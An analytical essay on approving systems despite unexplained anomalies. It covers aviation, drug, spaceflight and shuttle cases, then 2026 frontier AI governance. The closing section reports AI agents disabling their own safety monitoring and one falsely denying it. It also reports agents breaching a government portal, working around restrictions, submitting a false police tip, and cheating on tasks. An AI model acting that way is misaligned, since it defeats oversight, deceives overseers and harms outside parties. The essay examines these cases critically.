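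In the FAA's risk formula, the first group of changes was meant to lower F, the failure rate, but nobody could be sure by how much. The steel box was meant to lower CP, the chance that a failure would endanger the aircraft. Boeing could test the box directly by making batteries fail inside it, and the result didn't depend much on which of the 80 causes was responsible. The FAA had a much weaker basis for letting the 737 MAX fly after its first crash, when CP depended on how well pilots would carry out a checklist.

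Some outsiders had wanted a different battery. Elon Musk, whose companies used lithium-ion batteries in cars and spacecraft, said in January 2013 that the cells were too large and too close together, and that more incidents would eventually happen. Donald Sadoway, a battery researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed. The modified battery still had eight large cells in a small space. Four days after the FAA accepted it, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was still looking for the cause, held a hearing on how the FAA had approved the original battery.

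Batteries kept failing, as Musk had predicted, but Boeing was right that the box would hold. In January 2014, a cell failed in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the box. Another battery failed in November 2017 on a United Airlines flight approaching Paris, and the aircraft landed safely.

The NTSB finished its investigation in late 2014, more than 18 months after the restart. It concluded that the Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one cell but couldn't establish what had caused the short circuit. Japanese investigators couldn't fully explain the other failure either. If the FAA had waited for a complete explanation, the 787 might never have flown again. The airlines had already lost about 13 aircraft-years of service to the grounding.

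On JPL's scale, the fix counted as certain if the problem was described as a fire that could spread to the aircraft, but uncertain if it was described as a failing battery. A manager could have avoided a red flag by choosing the first description. This matters because a contained failure still leaves the aircraft without one of its batteries.

### Monitoring: natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping certain immune cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004, after one year of results from two-year trials. In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. A common and usually harmless virus causes PML, mostly in patients with very weak immune systems.

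A third case was already in the trial records but had been misdiagnosed. A man who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, had died in 2003 of what his doctors thought was a brain tumour. After the suspension, researchers re-examined his tissue and found PML. Two of the three patients had died.

Three cases were enough to implicate natalizumab, because PML was almost unknown in people with multiple sclerosis. But nobody knew why these three patients had fallen ill when thousands of others hadn't. Tarek Yousry and colleagues looked for further cases among more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, and found none. In 2006 they estimated the risk at one in 1,000 over an average of about 18 months of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

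One possible explanation was that natalizumab might be dangerous only in combination with other drugs that affect the immune system. Both of the patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it with interferon beta, which acts on the immune system, and the man with Crohn's disease had earlier taken drugs that suppress it. But everyone in the trial in which the two patients fell ill had received interferon, so the trial could hardly show whether natalizumab was safe without it.

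The benefits were large. In a two-year trial, disability worsened in 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% of those on placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 120 fewer would worsen and, at the estimated rate, about one would develop PML. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for the drug, because patients could have taken other treatments, and a measurable worsening is usually much less serious than PML.

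In March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back, but they divided over whether patients should have to try other drugs first. The FDA allowed it back in June with a warning, as it later did with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but for natalizumab it also required every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and infusion centre to enrol in a programme. Patients were to take natalizumab alone, and it was generally for those who had done badly on other drugs. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse asked about new symptoms. Doctors had to report on each patient three and six months after the first dose, and every six months after that.

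Monitoring couldn't prevent PML, and no drug reliably treated it. But doctors who caught it early could stop natalizumab to give the immune system a chance to fight the virus. The programme also gave researchers a nearly complete count of American patients and their outcomes, which voluntary reports could not provide.

In 2008, two years after the restart, doctors in Europe reported PML in two patients who were taking no other drug for multiple sclerosis, which ended the hope that natalizumab was safe on its own. By the end of February 2012 there were 212 confirmed cases among about 100,000 patients worldwide, and 46 of those patients had died. The rate was 2.1 in 1,000, about twice the estimate at the restart but still within its confidence interval. It was higher partly because the risk rises after two years of treatment, and few patients in the trials had taken the drug for that long.

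Researchers also worked out who was most at risk. In 2012, Gary Bloomgren and colleagues reported a rate of at most 0.09 in 1,000 among patients with no antibodies to the virus. The rate was about 11 in 1,000, more than 100 times higher, among patients who had antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. The FDA had approved a blood test for the antibodies that January, so doctors could keep most high-risk patients off the drug or stop treatment in time.

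This knowledge came from patients who fell ill after the restart. More laboratory work in 2006 might have suggested the blood test sooner, but nobody could have measured the risk after two years of treatment without treating people for that long. The restart was defensible because patients knew about the danger, had a serious disease and could choose other drugs. Restarting a vaccine given to healthy people would have been much harder to defend.

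### Changed use: the Artemis heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule is meant to bring astronauts back from the Moon at about 25,000 miles an hour. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. On Orion's first trip to the Moon and back, the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, pieces of the charred layer broke off in more than 100 places.

The cabin stayed cool, and a crew would have survived. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) described the damage as a significant risk to later crews, partly because the debris could have struck a parachute. Three of the four bolts that joined the capsule to its service module also melted more than expected, and engineers traced that to an error in their thermal model. NASA's leaders told the auditors that the agency might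 never find a definitive cause for the loss of char. The auditors recommended that NASA have a good understanding of the cause before launching a crew, and NASA agreed.

In December 2024, NASA announced that it had found the cause. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, climbed out to extend its range, and made its final descent. Between the dip and the descent, the shield was hot enough for the Avcoat to keep producing gas but too cool for it to form a porous layer of char through which the gas could escape. Pressure built up until the material cracked. Engineers had tested this kind of re-entry before the flight, but they missed the problem because the tests used much higher heating rates, which let the porous char form.

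NASA had good evidence for this explanation. A few areas of the Artemis I shield had been more porous from the start and hadn't cracked or lost char. Engineers also reproduced the cracking in the laboratory after improving their equipment to match the heating in flight. They ran 121 tests and examined about 200 samples from the shield.

The Artemis II capsule already had a shield of the same design, without the more porous Avcoat that NASA planned for Artemis III. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the route home. Orion would come in more steeply, without the long skip between dips into the atmosphere. Berger (2026) reports in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that this would cut the heating time from 14 minutes to 8, while Marín (2026) gives 20 and 13 minutes in *Artemisa II*.

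By NASA's account, the cause was known. The problem would still have been a red flag on JPL's scale, because JPL treats a fix as uncertain if it deals with the symptom and leaves the basic cause in place, and the shield was no more porous than before. Changing the route also depends more on the explanation than containment does. A steel box holds a burning battery whatever started the fire, but a new route helps only if engineers have correctly identified the dangerous conditions. The auditors warned that a different route could make the loss of char worse, and the one NASA chose did involve somewhat more heating for a couple of minutes.

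NASA's engineers therefore also checked what would happen if they were wrong. Berger reports that they exposed the structure beneath the shield to intense heat for 10 seconds to 10 minutes, as if large pieces of Avcoat had come off completely. They concluded that the capsule would hold together, keep the crew alive and float after landing. This was a form of containment, although ground tests on samples of the structure couldn't reproduce a whole capsule's re-entry.

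### The dissent over Artemis II

NASA had appointed an independent review team under Paul Hill, a former flight director. Two members at first opposed flying Orion's heat shield as built, according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*. Hill said the team argued over its findings sentence by sentence and ended up unanimous. The public version of the team's report was heavily redacted.

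Danny Olivas, a former astronaut and materials scientist who had followed the team's work, still had doubts in late 2025 and said he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a meeting where critics could question the engineers, and it changed Olivas's mind. He still called Orion's heat shield "deviant" in an interview carried by KEYT, but he thought NASA understood the problem.

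Charles Camarda, another former astronaut, had spent two decades working on thermal protection, and he was not persuaded. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) argues that NASA was reasoning as it had before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Camarda writes that NASA's tool for predicting cracks was based on samples a few inches across and couldn't predict when large pieces would break away from a curved shield 16.5 feet wide. He also points out that a laboratory test in 2019 had shown cracking, which the programme dismissed. NASA officials told the January meeting that the 2019 result had been ambiguous.

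His most specific objection was that about 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces had come off Artemis I during the first four minutes of heating, before the skip could have trapped any gas. He concluded that a new path "would do little" to prevent the losses.

Camarda also alleges that the leader of the review team told its members early on that they would all have to agree and could not include dissenting opinions. Hill, however, describes the members as persuading one another. Goddard's advice about minority reports didn't bind this team, but a minority report could have recorded the two doubters' objections and what changed their minds.

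As alternatives, NASA's leaders considered a second uncrewed flight around the Moon, a crewed flight that stayed in Earth orbit, and fitting the Artemis III shield early. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, told Berger that exchanging the capsules would have required too many modifications and that NASA wanted to make progress quickly. An uncrewed flight would have tested the new path without risking anyone, but it would have used up another rocket, and an earlier audit had put the cost of each of the first Artemis launches at about $4.1 billion. NASA in effect judged that, after its ground tests, the remaining risk to four people was too small to justify that cost. The astronauts had the same briefings and accepted the plan, although their commander, Reid Wiseman, had been sceptical at first.

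### What Artemis II found

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down safely on 10 April. Within weeks, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces, as the ground tests had suggested. The detailed results came out on 15 October. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that the shield lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Marín adds that inspectors found no wear around the bolts.

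The crew's safe return is weak evidence for NASA's explanation, because a crew would have survived Artemis I as well. It is also weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. With two successful returns and no other information, the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a capsule is 78% per flight.

The count of damaged places is much more informative, because the two sides had expected different results. The new path was similar to the old one for the first two and a half minutes, then briefly somewhat hotter. If Camarda was right that the early losses had nothing to do with the skip, Artemis II should have lost char in about 40 places or more. That figure is rough, because he was counting larger pieces and NASA was counting places, but the actual count of nine is far too low to fit it. His prediction about the path was wrong, though he may still be right that NASA's tools can't predict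 how large a piece will break off.

Hill, speaking in September as a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying", according to an Ars Technica report that *Raumfahrt* (2026) reprinted. He had also led the team that supported the decision to fly, so he was partly praising his own judgment.

Hill said the new path cut the distance Orion could travel after reaching the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which leaves fewer places to land if the weather turns bad. NASA plans to recover much of that range on later missions with the more porous Avcoat. The two flights so far are only indirect evidence for the new shield, because neither carried one made entirely of that material.

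## How warning signs came to be dismissed

Before each of the disasters that Camarda cited, Challenger and Columbia, part of the space shuttle behaved in a way its designers had ruled out, but the shuttle came home safely. Engineers took the safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and after a few more flights they came to expect the damage. When some of them later became alarmed, managers wanted proof of danger before acting. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, called this gradual acceptance the *normalization of deviance*.

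### Burned seals on the shuttle's boosters

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each "field joint" between segments kept the burning gas in. A leak there could destroy the shuttle. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings.

The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the first warnings to 1977. In a test that year, pressure made the booster joint open slightly, although its manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol defended it and NASA kept it. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the joint's two O-rings by 0.053 inches, and nobody raised this at the review before the next launch. By the end of 1982, Marshall's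 managers had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, but the agency waived that requirement in March 1983.

In February 1984 gas damaged two more O-rings. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Based on that 5% margin, NASA decided the problem was no obstacle to future launches.

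Technicians had also begun to check the seals before flight with higher air pressure. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through. In the joints at the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after one increase in pressure and to 88% after another. Thiokol and NASA knew the check could cause damage, but they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

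Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because rings had failed in tests only when the cut was three times as deep as the erosion on a recent flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that this misused the term. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. Feynman added that the formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and that some measurements were twice what it predicted.

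A nozzle joint from a flight in April 1985 then lost 0.171 inches of its first ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas began to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to address the problem before each flight, but he waived it six times in a row. He reasoned that the first ring had never sealed, that the leak check had been too gentle to reveal the fault, and that a stronger check would catch the next one. His reasoning was plausible, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joints.

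By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the chance of losing a crew was probably below about one in eight per flight. NASA's managers put the chance at one in 100,000, while Feynman found that working engineers put it closer to one in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the crews of two.

### What the temperature chart left out

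Forecasters expected a freezing night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986. On the coldest earlier launch, the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had been at about 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past the first ring in two field joints. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to follow the joint as it opened. They had tested this by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

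The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which gas had damaged the rings. These ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. But the managers left out the flights without damage, and so most of the exposure. The Commission found that field joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. One of those 20 should not count, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them. The Commission's list of flights also allows some further comparisons:

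| Damage counted | Flights at 63°F or below | Flights at 66°F or above | Chance that all four cold flights would have damage if temperature didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 250 |
| Field joints, since the stronger leak check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 90 |
| Field or nozzle joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 1 in 9 |

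All four cold flights came after the change in the leak check, which was itself causing damage, but the second row shows that the pattern remains after accounting for this. The third row shows how a careful engineer could have missed the pattern, because nozzle joints suffered damage in all weather and their results hide most of the effect. But Thiokol had already judged the field joints more dangerous, and a field joint failed on Challenger.

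Even a complete chart could not have shown what would happen at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of it.

### The eve of the launch

On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Witnesses told the Presidential Commission how the company came to reverse this advice. Mulloy rejected Lund's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody pointed out that soot had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the damaged joints, could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

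Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers decided in favour of launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

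Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said it took him several days to notice that the burden of proof had shifted. Nobody could have met that burden because, as Feynman remarked at the hearings, five of the joints held that cold morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could argue only that the risk was higher than usual, by an amount they couldn't calculate.

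### Foam strikes on Columbia

*History As Cause* (2003), by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes a similar history behind NASA's loss of Columbia, 17 years after Challenger. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, but on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the flight if they had known this would happen.

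Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. When NASA first saw a piece of the ramp missing, in 1983, it recorded an in-flight anomaly. Staff had to resolve such anomalies, or show that they were harmless, before the next launch. They closed this one by repairing the shuttle's tiles, without correcting whatever had made the foam come off.

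After another loss of foam in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said the loss of foam was not a safety issue. Managers came to use these descriptions almost interchangeably, even though accepting a risk means admitting there is a danger. By 1993 they were closing reports of lost foam partly because the loss was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had seen before and believed it understood.

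In October 2002, a piece of foam about the size of a shoebox broke off a ramp on the space shuttle's external tank and struck a booster. Managers did not record an in-flight anomaly this time. They asked for a study of the cause, but its deadline was eventually moved to after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At a review that month, the tank's managers argued for flying partly because foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight, but it had left out several earlier foam losses. Investigators later found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

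Foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers analysed the impact with a model called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. They discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests, but those tests had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times larger. The foam had made a hole in the hard carbon panels on the wing's front edge, but the engineers paid less attention to these panels, which many people at NASA believed foam could not break.

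The engineers wanted military photographs of the wing, and two NASA managers contacted the Defense Department about getting some. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, but she didn't ask the engineers who were studying the impact. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which they couldn't do without the pictures. The NRC's staff had faced a similar problem at Davis-Besse, where they needed evidence to justify a shutdown but could get it only by shutting the reactor down.

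According to notes of a conversation, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Investigators later described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that a manager should have asked for proof that Columbia had not been harmed.

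### Vioxx and an untested explanation

Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, accepted a harmless explanation for its first clear warning rather than treating a danger as normal. It never ran a trial designed to test that explanation.

In the VIGOR trial, researchers gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. Claire Bombardier and colleagues reported in 2000 that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, as Merck had hoped. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. (The published paper gave 17 because it left out three that occurred after a cut-off date.) If the drugs were equally safe for the heart, Vioxx would do this badly in about one in 1,300 trials.

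The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was reasonable in principle because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin typically prevents between a quarter and a third. Because the trial recorded few heart attacks, the true figure could be lower, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval is about 40%.

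Merck had some evidence on its side. Marvin Konstam and colleagues, most of them Merck employees, pooled the company's trials in 2001 and found no excess of heart attacks, strokes and similar events over placebo, but their result was compatible with an increase of up to 38%. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx presented the naproxen explanation without making clear it was only a hypothesis. The agency added the VIGOR results to the drug's label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

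The answer came from a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. About 2,600 people took either Vioxx or a placebo. In the Vioxx group, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after the VIGOR paper. At the rates in this trial, a placebo-controlled trial as large as VIGOR would probably have revealed the danger in about a year.

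Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in 2004 that Merck and the regulators could have acted even earlier. They combined the randomized trials and found that by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had suffered about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those on other treatments or placebo. VIGOR supplied much of that evidence, and Merck had explained its result by saying that naproxen, the comparison drug, prevented heart attacks. But observational studies gave an independent reason to doubt this explanation, because people taking naproxen had only about 14% fewer heart attacks.

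### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people learn the wrong lesson from a lucky escape. In their 2008 study, students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who had skipped some checks on an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the Sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed, although the manager made the same decisions in all three versions.

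In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive, compared with roughly one in eight of those who weren't told.

Their choice had some justification. If the 40% figure was doubtful, the rover's survival was a reason to lower it, though a weak one, because a rover facing a 40% risk in each storm would survive three in a row 22% of the time. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the same odds feel less dangerous.

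Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In their hurricane scenarios, people who heard only that earlier storms had left a house unharmed took fewer precautions. If they also heard that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, they took more. A 2016 study of American airlines by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern. Between 1990 and 2007, airlines' safety improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after other near misses. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a Lion Air crew had a near miss but landed safely, and others failed to recognise its significance.

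Participants in the laboratory studies had no lives at stake and no engineers to consult, and most of this research comes from one small group of researchers. The airline results suggest that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, but a statistical study of accident rates cannot show what managers were thinking.

### How many dismissed warnings were harmless

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission found a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers had reported and analysed the erosion and taken it through the required reviews, and that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. At the time, the warnings were mixed or weak, or had become routine. For example, after the erosion of November 1981, the field joints showed no damage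 for more than two years. In August 1985, Thiokol itself told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on a solution.

Vaughan is largely right that people followed the rules during the years of reviews, but they broke one important rule. NASA required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the managers above it, and the Commission found that those managers apparently never heard about this one. Where people did follow the rules, that is more a reason to criticise the rules than to defend the decision.

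The more general objection is that investigators find warnings in the file on the part that failed but rarely read the files on parts that didn't fail. Boisjoly did warn in July 1985, before the accident, that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". But nobody knows how many equally worried memos engineers wrote about problems that never hurt anyone.

As a partial check, Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger, and found the same gradual weakening of standards. NASA's original rule required sample engines to run without failing for twice as long as the approved limit, and the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which it had already found cracks, and then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure. Later tests found cracks at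 1,150 seconds. No shuttle was ever lost because of its main engines, so the same slide in standards can end harmlessly.

The shuttle's waivers allow a rough estimate of how often an accepted problem destroyed a shuttle. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, *Florida Today*, 2005) reported that Columbia launched with 1,672 waivers on systems whose failure could destroy the shuttle, twice as many as at the time of Challenger. Two accepted problems, the seals on Challenger and the foam on Columbia, destroyed shuttles, or about one for every 840 waivers. But many waivers were duplicates or covered parts that no longer flew, and a review after the Columbia accident cut the total for all systems from nearly 6,000 to about 500. If the critical ones shrank by the same proportion, about 140 covered real problems, and about one in 70 of those destroyed a shuttle.

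Neither ratio is precise. Many waivers covered a known departure from a requirement, such as a missing backup, not an anomaly. NASA had accepted the foam through a hazard report rather than a waiver. Counting only lost shuttles also leaves out waived problems that nearly caused a disaster.

Even so, halting flights for every such problem would have meant losing a lot of flying time. The two accidents grounded the shuttle for about 62 months in all. Halting for each of 140 problems would have grounded it for less time only if the average halt lasted less than two weeks. For all 1,672 problems, the limit would have been about a day. This comparison leaves out the 14 deaths and the loss of two shuttles, so NASA could have justified longer halts, but not the months it might take to find the cause of every problem.

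NASA could have plotted the flights against temperature in two weeks and reserved long halts for the few problems that still looked dangerous. JPL's red-flag ratings sort problems in a similar way. The seals would have stood out by mid-1985, because they had no reliable backup and one had eroded to nearly twice the model's limit. The foam would have been harder to pick out, because NASA had no agreed maximum for the damage it could do, apart from the original design limits, which debris had exceeded on every flight.

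## Frontier AI approvals in 2026 and the anomalies they face

A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest ones work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with software and websites instead of only answering questions. In the United States, the developer tests its own model and decides whether the results are good enough to release it, much as NASA decides whether its own spacecraft are safe to fly. No federal law requires an agency's approval first, and Congress has not given any agency a specific power to halt a frontier model that looks dangerous.

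### Who can stop a model today

The Trump administration at first wanted less AI regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the administration shifted the focus from safety, which President Biden had emphasized, to beating China. By mid-2026 it had become more cautious. In June, around the time Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In August the White House added a voluntary testing framework. A developer can decline the tests, or release a model after a bad result, without breaking federal law.

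On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for these commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who found a serious problem would have no legal power to stop a release.

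The administration may have more control than the word "voluntary" suggests, because officials reportedly influence who gets access to new models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a bill that would make federal approval compulsory, which they say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already wait for a kind of permission, but without a published standard or a right of appeal. Such influence can stop a dangerous model or a safe one whose developer has fallen out with the government, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

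The European Union has much clearer legal power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission's position resembles the FAA's after it has certified an aircraft.

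The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin, by criteria they choose themselves. The code also covers something close to an unexplained anomaly. If new evidence seriously undermines a developer's argument that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must revise the safety report it gave the Commission, even if nobody has been hurt.

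AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the binding laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires state approval before a release. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for an incident report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere.

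So a Californian official can penalise a developer for hiding an incident, but needs some other law to stop the model that caused it.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

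On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases that were harder to explain. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent in their tasks, which it called "benign", but admitted it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have suspended its agents after this or the earlier disclosures.

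These two cases apparently did little harm, but they matter because developers rely on monitoring to find out about misbehaviour. An agent that weakens monitoring may also hide the next anomaly, which makes a clean record afterwards less reassuring.

Anthropic had published its own account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

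Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This interim measure did not affect customers, who could still buy and use Claude. It protected outsiders from Anthropic's tests, but it also made the tests less like real use, which could hide the behaviour the company needs to understand. NASA's early tests of Orion's heat shield had the same weakness.

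Neither company appears to have published how many tasks its agents carried out over the same period, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Nineteen cases would be about one in 53,000 if the agents carried out a million tasks, or one in 53 million if they carried out a billion. The clustering in May and June is equally hard to interpret, because the agents may have behaved worse in those months or done more work, or OpenAI may have searched its logs for those months more carefully.

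An incident rate is alarming only in comparison with the rate the safety model predicted, so a denominator alone would not be enough. Two smoking batteries on the 787, for example, plainly contradicted Boeing's prediction. AI developers test their models before release and publish many of the results, but they rarely commit to a maximum rate of misbehaviour in use. Without that limit, a developer can describe almost any number of incidents as rare.

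### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in early December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios and gives the share of runs in which each model cheated:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
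| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

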